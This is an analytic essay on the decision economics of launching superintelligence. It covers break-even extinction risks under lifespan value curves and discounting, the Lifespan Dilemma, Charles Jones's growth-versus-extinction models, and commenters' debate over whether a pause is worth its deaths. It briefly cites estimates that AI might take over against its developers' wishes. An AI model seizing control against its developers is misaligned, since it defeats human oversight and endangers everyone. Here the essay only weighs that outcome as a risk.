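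A lower score in a time trade-off means a person gave up a larger share of their years to escape the same illness. They may value later years less, or they may believe that 30 years of arthritis are worse, year for year, than ten. The standard gamble cannot show which explanation is right, because it offers the same number of years with and without the illness. *Cultural beliefs, utility values, and health technology assessment* hypothesizes that answers to time trade-offs partly reflect how patient people in a given country are, while answers to standard gambles reflect their culture's attitude to risk.

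Bostrom reports that estimates of how value changes with the length of a life typically make value proportional to *L* raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he takes his settings for γ from that range. He cites Bleichrodt and Pinto, who in 2005 fitted both power curves and exponential curves, which are bounded. In a 2006 paper by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, a power curve predicted best overall. Bostrom also tried an exponential curve, using about 250 where the illustration uses 50, and found broadly similar launch dates.

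These findings count against the bounded illustration, but they cannot rule out a curve that flattens later. Ten years is the most common period in surveys that value health states, and nobody can speak from experience about living for two centuries. Curves that agree over familiar lifespans can differ greatly beyond them. Bostrom's middle curve and the bounded illustration both make 40 years worth 1.67 times as much as 20, yet they imply break-even risks of 93% and 45% for the launch. A careful survey that covered other periods could still distinguish them, since 20 years is worth 1.82 times as much as ten on the bounded curve and 1.67 times as much on Bostrom's, but applying either curve to the year 1,000 would remain guesswork.

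### Caring less about distant years

Time discounting gives each further year a fixed percentage less weight than the year before, even if a person will value that year fully when it arrives. This percentage is the discount rate ρ. Bostrom points out that ρ should reflect only impatience, not the chance of being dead by then, because the model already counts deaths separately.

In the choice between launching now and never launching, discounting has the same effect as adding ρ to the yearly risk of death. Refusing is worth 1/(*m*₀ + ρ) and success is worth 1/(*m*₁ + ρ), so if life is equally good in both cases the break-even risk is

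*p* = 1 − (*m*₁ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ).

Suppose the annual hazard of death is 1/40 after refusing the gamble and 1/1,400 after winning it. At a discount rate of 1.5%, refusing is worth 25 discounted years and winning is worth 64. An even chance of winning is therefore worth 32, so a person should accept. At 3%, refusing is worth 18 years and an even chance of winning 33 is worth only about 16, so the person should refuse. The answer changes at a rate of about 2.4%. In 2008, one of Caplan's readers made a similar calculation for a healthy 20-year-old and concluded that accepting even odds of immortality required a discount rate below 3%.

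Discounting caps the value of a long life, much as the bounded curve does. A 2% discount rate produces exactly the curve 1 − exp(−*L*/50). At 3%, an endless life is worth only 33 years, and extending the prize from 1,400 years to billions raises the break-even risk by about one percentage point.

Better years are another matter, as the table shows for the three discount rates that Bostrom uses.

| Discount rate | Break-even risk, life as good as now | Break-even risk, life twice as good |
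|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

If success also makes life twice as good, the person who refused at a 3% discount rate should accept. The break-even risk in the last column never falls below 50%, whatever the discount rate, because even an impatient person starts enjoying the better life at once. This assumes that utopia begins on launch day. At 3%, a life 12% better than now is enough to make the 50-50 gamble worth taking.

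Quality matters just as much when a person both discounts the future and values each extra year less than the last. With all of Bostrom's middle settings (a 3% discount rate, γ = 0.26 and life in utopia twice as good as life now), the break-even risk is 61%. It falls to 35% if life in utopia is only as good as life now. For someone who accepts those settings for patience and caution, how good utopia would be in its first few decades therefore matters more than whether it lasts a thousand years or a billion. Quality also matters for the button, which at a 3% discount rate is worth pressing only if life in utopia is at least 2.7 times as good as life now.

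Impatience is harder to defend than Chappell's view of a whole life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 40-year-old gives the year they turn 100 about a sixth of the weight of the present year, but it won't feel any less important to them when they reach it. By Chappell's test, this looks like a bias that a later self would regret. He says in the comments that his own argument does not rest on discounting.

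### What each view costs

Someone who accepts an unbounded curve must also accept some gambles that will almost certainly fail. On Bostrom's middle curve without discounting, a one-in-a-million chance of about five billion years is as good as 40 years for certain. People who expect utopia to last billions of years cannot dismiss that gamble on the grounds that five billion years is absurdly long.

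Yudkowsky based *The Lifespan Dilemma* on an argument by Wei Dai. Dai had pointed out that if the value of a lifespan is unbounded, a person must be willing to swap an 80% chance of a very long life for a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer one. Dai thought this was a good reason to reject unbounded value. Yudkowsky saw that the swap could be broken into small steps, each of which looks worth taking.

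His story begins with a customer who has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a salesman offers to extend the long life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years while multiplying the chance of getting it by 99.9999%, which lowers that chance from 80% to 79.99992%. The salesman then keeps making the same kind of offer for free. After about 2.3 billion trades, the customer has one chance in 10^1000 of an indescribably long life and will otherwise be dead within an hour. When the salesman offers the original gamble back for another penny, the customer gladly pays, and has spent two cents in total to return to the starting position.

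Diminishing returns alone do not prevent this. Yudkowsky considers the case in which value grows only with the logarithm of lifespan, so that returns diminish much more sharply than under any of Bostrom's settings. The first trade still raises the logarithm from ten billion to 10^(10^10). One reader advised refusing at some arbitrary step, since human motives are inconsistent anyway, but the refused trade would be just as good as the one before it. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him. steven0461 and Yudkowsky write in *Lifespan Dilemma* that escaping it seems to require either a bounded value function or no longer maximising expected value.

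Beckstead and Thomas show that the escape has a price too. In their version, a dying person has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades the ticket promises 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. They prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

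- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit, however good, the theory prefers an arbitrarily tiny chance of something big enough.
- **Timidity:** at some point the theory allows a person to turn down any increase in a benefit, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Someone who maximises expected value will be reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. A person with Bostrom's undiscounted curve takes all 50,000 trades, because each multiplies the prize's value by 5.5 and its probability by 0.999. A person with the bounded illustration stops after three, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. They refuse 10,000 years at 99.6%, and would refuse even a trillion years at that probability.

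That refusal does look odd, but the timid person loses far less by it than the reckless person, who dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas object to timidity mainly when the benefit is something like the number of lives saved. They argue that if the total value of good lives were bounded, the importance of helping people here could depend on how many good lives there had been in distant galaxies, which we cannot affect. They concede that a bound is more plausible for the years of one person's life, though they doubt it even there. They cite Bernard Williams for the classic defence of such a bound.

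The usual argument for such a bound is that a very long life would become boring. In *Value in Very Long Lives*, Greene (2017) describes a prominent philosophical view that boredom and similar states would be unavoidable in a much longer life. Bostrom rejects a related view, that a life is like a cup which is full after about 70 years. He suspects that people find it convincing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, all of which a successful launch is supposed to remove. This is a fair reply to anyone picturing an ordinary 90-year-old, but it does not answer Chappell, who assumed good health throughout and whose point was about what people want to do with their lives.

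A bound on the total value of good years also doesn't limit the total badness of bad ones. Beckstead and Thomas think that further years of a bad life do not become less bad as they add up. If so, a small chance of lasting misery counts much more against the gamble than when every year counts equally. In the bounded illustration, all the good years in an endless life are worth only 50 times as much as a first good year. If misery is unbounded, and each miserable year is as bad as that first year is good, a 1% chance of 1,400 miserable years lowers the break-even risk of death from 45% to 16%.

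People can avoid the Lifespan Dilemma without refusing the 50/50 launch. They could ignore extremely small probabilities, which would stop the devil's trades without affecting a 50/50 gamble. They could also set the bound on value very high. If the 50 in the illustration were 10,000, value would still be bounded and the devil's trades would still end, but the break-even risk for 1,400 years would be 97% again. A person who refuses the 50/50 gamble because of diminishing value needs a curve that flattens within roughly a normal lifetime, so that the 40 years they already expect are worth at least half as much as the 1,400.

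## AI that brings wealth or longer life: Jones's model of growth against extinction

A successful launch might make people much richer, let them live much longer, or both. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk each benefit would justify. For a society with ordinary caution about money, wealth alone justifies very little risk, but longer life can justify a lot.

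### Adopt AI now, or never

Jones imagines a planner who decides on society's behalf whether to adopt AI. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year and gives later years less weight. Adopting AI carries a one-time risk, δ, that everyone dies at once, and death counts as zero. The planner should therefore adopt if

U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI).

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI). This is the earlier break-even formula, with a society's well-being in place of one person's years.

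In the model, AI can speed up the growth of consumption and lower the death rate. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%. The death rate either stays at 1% or, in a second case, falls to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

### Why infinite income is worth only a small risk

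Jones gives a year of life the value

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where *c* is a person's consumption, with the US average today set at 1. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. (Bostrom's γ does the same for extra years, so the two numbers are not comparable.) The constant *ū* sets how good life is compared with death.

To find *ū*, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US safety policy values a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. If γ is 2, the formula becomes

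*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

A year at today's average consumption is then worth 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, doubling it again gives 6.75, and infinite consumption gives 7, only a sixth more than today. If incomes would otherwise stay at today's level forever, this gain would justify an extinction risk of up to one in seven. But at the planner's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, so the cut-off falls to 7.1%.

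The answer is very different when γ is 1, because value then grows with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of value, without limit, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a γ above 1.

The table gives his cut-offs.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income, same death rate |
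|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If utopia brought only wealth, people who call a 10% risk of extinction insane would be right at either of the two higher levels of risk aversion in Jones's model, however great the wealth.

A simpler model in the same paper shows how sensitive the logarithmic case is to the yearly risk. The planner can run AI for as long as they like, gaining 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the same planner should never switch the AI on, because a year of life is already worth more than five times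 a year's consumption. With γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops after four and a half years, having made people 57% richer at a total risk of 4%.

### Longer life and extinction "in the same units"

Halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Longer life accounts for nearly all of the higher cut-off. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the cut-off would still be about 26% when γ is 2.

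Jones explains that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra income adds less and less to well-being as people get richer, but extra survival adds whole years, each worth as much as the years people already have. In the simpler model, a person's chance of surviving *T* years is exp(−(δ + *m*)*T*), where *m* is the ordinary death rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk. Only the sum of the two matters, a point Jones also made in slides he presented in August 2025: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." An AI that removed one percentage point of ordinary mortality could therefore add one point of extinction risk without changing anyone's chance of survival.

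If income is left out entirely, the cut-off is

δ = 1 − (*r* + *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates without and with AI, and *r* is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets *r* at 1%, so halving the death rate justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. The formula is the one for an impatient person choosing between launching now and never, except for the birth rate, which causes trouble later.

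A life expectancy of 200 is low compared with other utopias. With Bostrom's post-launch death rate of 0.07% a year, 10% growth and γ at 2, the cut-off rises to almost exactly 50%, so Jones's planner would need something close to an end to ageing before the coin flip broke even. Bostrom's own figure of 97% is much higher mainly because it is calculated without discounting.

Jones acknowledges that the two kinds of death are equivalent only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason to doubt that view. In their models, having children can partly or fully hedge against a person's own death, but not against extinction.

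### Doubling life expectancy with no discounting

Jones also has an example that comes very close to the 50/50 gamble. Suppose that *N* people are born each year, each lives for exactly *LE* years, and every year is worth *u*. Without discounting, the society's welfare is

*W* = (1 − δ) × *N* × *LE* × *u*.

If AI doubles *LE*, it doubles welfare, so the planner should accept any extinction risk up to 50%. For example, with 100 million births a year, a society whose members live to 100 has 10 billion people alive at any time. If they live to 200, it has 20 billion. A 50% chance of 20 billion people and a 50% chance of none average out to 10 billion.

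This is the gamble that either doubles or ends a person's remaining life, applied to a society. A failed launch would also prevent all later births, but this does not make the planner more cautious, because a successful launch would double the lives of those future people too. This result assumes that the planner values total well-being. A planner who cared about the average well-being of the people alive in a given year would accept no risk, because longer lives would not make any year better. The cut-off also falls below 50% if the second hundred years of a life are worth less than the first hundred.

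### When caring about the future raises the acceptable risk

Philosophers who give great weight to future generations usually conclude that humanity should be very careful to avoid extinction. Jones's model supports that conclusion if AI brings only wealth. When he lowers *r* from 1% to −0.45%, the cut-off for infinite income at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner cares more about the long ordinary future that extinction would destroy. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in *r* raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%.

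Most of that jump comes from people who do not exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a thousand years there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. A planner who discounts the future heavily gives them little weight. But at *r* = −0.45%, the effective discount rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. This makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable, so a one-in-eleven chance of getting it is worth as much as refusing AI.

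Anyone who wants AI for the sake of people now alive can't use the 91% cut-off. Jones recognises the concern about constant birth rates, and offers the example with *N* births a year to show that the assumption is unimportant. The example does show that low discounting is compatible with accepting large risks, but once the number of births is fixed, the cut-off is 50% rather than 91%.

Tom Houlden's summary of the model for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, describes a version that avoids this problem by separating the rate at which people discount their own future from the rate at which the planner discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of about 25%, even with infinite income as well. According to Jones's 2025 slides, the planner would still accept about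 this much risk with a social discount rate of zero. This makes the 25% figure much better supported than the 91%.

### Changing the assumptions

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony thought it silly to assume that an AI able to double lifespans and produce infinite growth would leave the birth rate unchanged. Such an AI might also create digital minds that deserve moral consideration. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's original model. The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth until it exceeds 100%, which makes no sense.

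To prevent this, harsimony made the planner cautious about gambling with the size of the population. Valuing the logarithm of population lowered the cut-off to 36%, and a more cautious curve lowered it to 8%. The exact figures deserve little trust, because the logarithmic version sets the starting population to one for convenience. The logarithm of one is zero, which is also the value the model gives to extinction, so counting people in different units would change the answer. But a planner who values each additional person less than the one before has much less reason to risk the people who already exist.

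The value assigned to a life-year, six times consumption, affects only the wealth half of the argument. At γ = 2, halving it to three would raise the cut-off for infinite income from 7.1% to 12.5%, and doubling it to twelve would lower the cut-off to 3.8%. Neither change would affect the 25% cut-off for a halved death rate.

The figure of six is also American, and Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk for growth. Someone with half the average American's consumption and γ at 2 would accept a 10% risk for fast growth alone, about twice the average American's 4.9%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones explained that this is because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person. He added that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

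However, the curve gives implausible results for the very poor. At γ = 2, the value of a year of life falls to zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that people who live on less, a large part of humanity, would be no worse off dead, though most of them would say their lives are worth living.

*The Economics of p(doom)* has the opposite problem. If AI raises growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3%, its planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of 45% with logarithmic utility, about 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5 (misprinted in the text as 0.0028%), and roughly 0.001% with a curvature of 2. The paper measures consumption against a subsistence minimum, and the figures in its table imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The value of life is then already so close to its ceiling that more wealth adds almost nothing. These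 calculations also leave out any benefit from AI extending lives.

The ceiling may be the weakest part of the case against risking extinction for wealth. Houlden reports an objection that infinite wealth buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because new medicines and electronics exist. AI might likewise invent things worth having that no amount of money can buy today. If it doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, people reached the new ceiling at once, and lifespans stayed the same, the cut-off at γ = 2 would be about 54%. Jones shows that more of what rich people already have is worth little risk, but people who want a utopia may want things that don't exist yet.

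### What happens if the planner can wait

Jones's richer model leaves out the option of adopting AI later. He says it may be best to delay adoption until the risk stops falling, and then apply calculations like his.

Houlden began with a smaller change to the simpler model, letting the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is switched off. With 10% growth under AI, a yearly extinction risk of 1% and nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. In the original version, the planner took much of the risk because the only alternative was a stagnant economy.

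Houlden then allowed a six-month pause that reduced the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when extra income kept much of its value, and only if the planner also discounted the future little or got the larger reduction. In another version, the planner chose how long to pause while the risk fell by 10% or 20% a year, and in some cases the best pause lasted five or 13 years. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for this version and said that, with the error corrected, pausing is better in further cases. The only drawback of waiting in this model is delayed income, because the model leaves out any cures that AI might bring.

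*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much waiting could reduce the risk from AI. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Putting all computing power into safety research before developing AI lowers the risk to 8%, even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. With γ at 2, Jones's planner would refuse a 75% risk even for infinite income and a halved death rate. The planner would accept an 8% risk for fast growth and a halved death rate, but not for growth alone. The comparison with Jones's extinction risk is rough, because Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which people might survive.

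### What reducing the risk is worth

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He again values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

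How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI poses a 1% extinction risk over ten years, safety spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. These figures count only the benefits to people now alive.

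Jones's planner accepts a 25% risk of extinction for longer lives, yet Jones would also spend a sixth of GDP to remove a third of a percentage point of extinction risk. These results are compatible because the break-even risk is only the level below which the gamble is better than refusing it. A society that would accept a 25% risk still gains from every point it can remove, just as a heart patient can agree to a dangerous operation and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

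In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is far more than anyone spends now. His modelling suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his February slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he called $100 billion a year easy to justify.

He has also become more doubtful that fast growth would come soon. The essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* appeared in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), reports that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth for some time. This is because production needs many different tasks, and the ones that machines can't yet do, which he calls weak links, hold back the rest.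 According to a Princeton BCF summary of his model with Christopher Tonetti, explosive growth may be delayed by 75 years.

That would leave almost no case for gambling on wealth. If the extinction risk came at the start but growth stayed at 2% for 75 years before rising to 10%, the cut-off at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 0.25%. The danger could well come first, since Jones warns in the working paper's abstract that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits. A hacker with a powerful AI needs to break only one link, such as the financial system or a virology lab.

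Companies may launch AI even when a planner would refuse. Jones told Gilson that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab can tell itself that it might be safer than its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race and finds that once the market is large enough, firms compete to build human-level AI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

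## Putting the launch off by one year: deaths in the meantime against a lower risk

Suppose humanity can either launch superintelligence today or wait a year and launch it at a lower risk. If it waits, some people will die during the year who would have reached utopia had today's launch gone well. By the rule Riggs gave under Grace's post, waiting is worth it only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than one percentage point, because about 1% of people die each year.

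Riggs put the risk at about 10%, so whether he would support a slowdown depended on how much it would lower that figure. By his rule, someone who puts the risk below 1% should not wait, because a delay could not lower it by a full percentage point. He assumed that every living person counts equally and that expected value is the right measure, although he admitted that it only mostly matched his intuitions.

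### The exact condition

Let *p* be the extinction risk of launching today, *p*′ the risk of launching in a year, and *m* the chance of dying in between. If the launch happens today, a person reaches utopia with probability 1 − *p*. If it happens in a year, they have to survive the year and then the launch. Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting is better if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*.

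Rearranging this gives the cut in risk that the year has to deliver:

*p* − *p*′ > (1 − *p*) × *m*/(1 − *m*).

Riggs's rule is *p* − *p*′ > *m*. The two conditions are almost the same when *p* is small, but at high risks his rule requires a larger reduction in risk than necessary.

If 1,000 people face a launch today with a 50% risk of death, 500 of them survive on average. If they wait a year, ten die in the meantime, and the launch must then give the remaining 990 a 50.5% chance of survival to leave 500 alive. Waiting therefore breaks even if the risk falls from 50% to 49.5%, which is half the cut that Riggs requires. The ten who die would have had only a 50% chance of surviving a launch today, so waiting deprives each of them of that chance of utopia, not of a certain one.

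The table uses a death rate of 1% a year.

| Risk of launching today | Break-even risk in a year | Cut needed, in points | Cut as a share of today's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.00 | All of it |
| 4% | 3.03% | 0.97 | 24% |
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 50% | 49.49% | 0.51 | 1% |
| 90% | 89.90% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

At an initial risk of 4%, a year's delay is justified if it removes about a quarter of the risk, while at 50% it needs to remove only a hundredth. A high initial risk therefore makes waiting much easier to justify, but waiting can be justified without one. Lukas Gloor, in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, puts the risk of ruin at 70% but complains that people argue too much about that number and too little about whether pausing would lower it. He thinks a pause could be right even at 5%. By the formula, he is correct if a year's pause would remove about a fifth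 of that 5%.

Bostrom finds the same balance in his models of longer delays, where the result depends mainly on the risks of dying before the launch and of dying because it goes wrong. He also cites a simpler 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when safety improves at the same proportional rate as background risk accumulates. The example with 1,000 people fits this, since raising the chance of success from 50% to 50.5% is a proportional improvement of 1%.

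Riggs's rounded 1% is closer to the American death rate than to the world's. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3.09 million deaths in 2025, or about 0.9% of the population. At the world rate of 0.77%, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by 0.70 percentage points for someone who starts with a 10% risk, and by 0.39 points for someone who starts with a 50% risk.

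The condition also leaves out the ordinary year people live while they wait. Compared with 1,400 years of utopia, that year is worth only as much as lowering the risk by about 0.07 percentage points, so it makes little difference unless the launch is very likely to fail. If 1% of people die each year, the extra year alone justifies waiting once the risk passes about 93%, even if waiting makes the launch no safer.

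J Bostock, a commenter on Grace's post, argued that a five-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed a catastrophe. Barnett answered that this would be true of an asteroid, which brings no benefits, but that delaying AI also delays the medicine it could produce. Among people who value every year equally, Bostock's argument works only for those who think catastrophe is almost certain.

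The extra year of ordinary life matters more to someone who discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3%, a utopia where life is as good as now is worth only 33 undiscounted years, so one ordinary year is a noticeable fraction of it. Someone who starts at a 10% risk then needs the delay to cut it by only about half a percentage point. Someone who starts at 50% needs no cut, because at that discount rate they would rather never launch.

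### Rates from 1% to 0.002%

People in the thread gave very different answers about how large a cut in risk would justify a year's delay. Each answer implies a view about how bad extinction is compared with ordinary deaths. If a year's deaths, 0.77% of humanity, are as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction, extinction is almost eight times as bad as the same number of people dying separately. The table gives this ratio for each proposal, assuming a low initial risk.

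| Proposal | Smallest cut worth a year's delay, in points | How bad extinction is, compared with as many separate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Riggs's rule | 1 | About the same |
| Greenblatt's guess at common sense | 0.1 | 8 times |
| habryka's guess at what societies would endorse | 0.01 | 80 times |
| Greenblatt's own values | 0.002 | 400 times |

Barnett thought common sense was closer to 1 than to 0.1. He said it was not unreasonable to save billions of people from ageing even if this raised existential risk by a tiny amount. He thought this would seem unreasonable only to people with the unusual and arguably extreme view that existential risk matters vastly more than everything else.

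Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about what the common-sense view is. He thought most people do not think death is so bad after a reasonably long and healthy life, and that they care more about their children and about humanity having a future than about defeating ageing. He does not share their attitude to death in old age, but he describes himself as mostly longtermist, meaning he gives great weight to the distant future. His longtermism explains why his own rate is so low.

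For himself, he first said that a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, because he was also counting dangers unrelated to AI. A nuclear war or a terrible pandemic during the delay could leave people building powerful AI under worse government, and he put the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year. These dangers are a real drawback of waiting, but in the formula they belong in *p*′, the risk of the later launch. Without them, he would accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

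habryka, another commenter, had objected that 0.1 was far too high. He would be extremely surprised if any government in the world knowingly took a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. When Greenblatt explained about the other dangers, habryka agreed that the figure made sense with them included.

Greenblatt was less sure about governments, which seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice. He also suspected that people might refuse to add 0.1% to the risk to gain a year, but also refuse to wait a year to remove 0.1%. Both choices trade a year against 0.1% of risk, so anyone who refuses both is favoring whatever is already happening and isn't weighing time against risk at a consistent rate.

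A low rate does not require special concern about extinction. Riggs noted that a parent who cared mostly about their young children should accept a year's delay for a cut in risk of 0.1 points, or possibly even 0.02. Young children very rarely die in any given year, so waiting exposes them to very little risk.

### Greenblatt and Barnett disagree about the facts

Barnett began by saying that his disagreements with others often came down to values. By the end of his exchange with Greenblatt, he suspected that the two of them disagreed mainly about facts, and the numbers support this.

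Greenblatt put the chance of literal extinction at about 6%, fairly close to Barnett's 4%. But Greenblatt also thought there was a 30% chance that AI would take over against its developers' wishes, and that if it did, about half of humanity would die on average.

On those estimates, about 85% of people now alive would survive without a pause. Greenblatt thought a well-timed two-year pause might cut the takeover risk by a half or a third. About 1.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that pause, but 89% to 91% would survive both the pause and the arrival of powerful AI. The pause is therefore clearly worth it even for someone who counts only living people and weighs every death equally. This result does not depend on Greenblatt's low exchange rate.

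Barnett doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. At the world death rate, a one-year pause would have to remove almost a fifth of the 4% risk he estimated to be worth it under Riggs's rule. If it removed only a hundredth, or 0.04 percentage points, the answer would depend on values. The pause would not be worth it under Riggs's rule or Greenblatt's version of common sense, but it would be at habryka's rate or Greenblatt's own. Values therefore matter much more for people who think a pause would lower the risk a little than for people who think it would lower it a lot.

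Barnett is doubtful partly because he thinks safety research needs feedback from AI in real use, which a pause would interrupt. He also fears that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world less free.

Greenblatt imagines pausing only further advances in general ability, starting when AI systems can do all the work of safety researchers. Companies could keep using existing systems, which answers part of Barnett's objection. Without a pause, he thinks AI might go from human expert level to far beyond it in less than a year. People might then have only a few months to work on safety with the help of expert-level systems, and developers might spend about 7% of their effort on it. A two-year pause could allow roughly ten times as long for this work, with ten times the share of effort.

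Greenblatt admits that more work might not reduce the risk in proportion, but it is hard to see how a hundred times as much work could achieve almost nothing unless the problem is nearly solved or hopeless. But his case depends heavily on when the delay happens. If it came a year before such systems exist, just as many people would die in the meantime, and researchers would spend the extra time without their most useful tools.

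### What spending and birth rates reveal

Barnett supported his view of common sense with revealed preferences, meaning what people's actions show they value. He pointed out that people spend enormous sums on health care and medical research but very little on preventing human extinction, which also gets negligible political attention. He added that if society cared much about the distant future, the US government would have less debt, people would probably save more, and birth rates would not be falling so sharply.

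Greenblatt replied that the same method would show that people hardly care about dying of old age. They invest even less in research on ageing than in preventing catastrophes, and many neglect things that would help them live considerably longer. He thought their behaviour showed much more concern for children living full lives. He therefore started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and roughly halved it to allow for this concern. This again gave him about 0.1 points, although he had little sympathy for the method.

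Barnett answered that a great deal of research on ageing goes under other names. Campaigns against smoking slow damage to the lungs, for example, and much of ordinary medicine keeps older people alive for longer. He predicted that most people would pay high prices for a treatment proven to slow ageing. Greenblatt agreed that society cares substantially about older people living longer, but still guessed that people would say the deaths of children and younger adults matter five to ten times as much as whether others live to 130.

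Debt, savings and birth rates are weak evidence on this question. They may show that people care little about generations far in the future, but extinction in the next few years would kill children who are already alive. Someone can choose to have one child instead of three and still care intensely about whether that child grows up. Greenblatt similarly explained that he used the term "humanity's future" to mean people's children leading normal lives, and several generations after them, rather than the next million years.

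Governments' spending on asteroid defence is more relevant, because a large asteroid could also kill everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut the risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is about $750,000 per life saved on average, a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as a benchmark. Taken at face value, the spending suggests that Americans care less about dying all at once than about dying separately, which would count against every rate below Riggs's.

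Chevalier offers two other explanations. The public may struggle to judge very small risks, and countries may hope that someone else will pay for a defence that protects everyone. Both are plausible, particularly since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey she cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all. If either explanation is right, low spending is weak evidence of how bad people think extinction would be.

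habryka and Bostrom had a similar argument in the comments under Bostrom's paper. habryka cited climate rules that look decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years as signs that governments care about people not yet conceived. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the current population, and that their debts may leave future generations worse off overall. habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter noted that societies give no priority to extreme longevity either, and that most people who discuss it disapprove.

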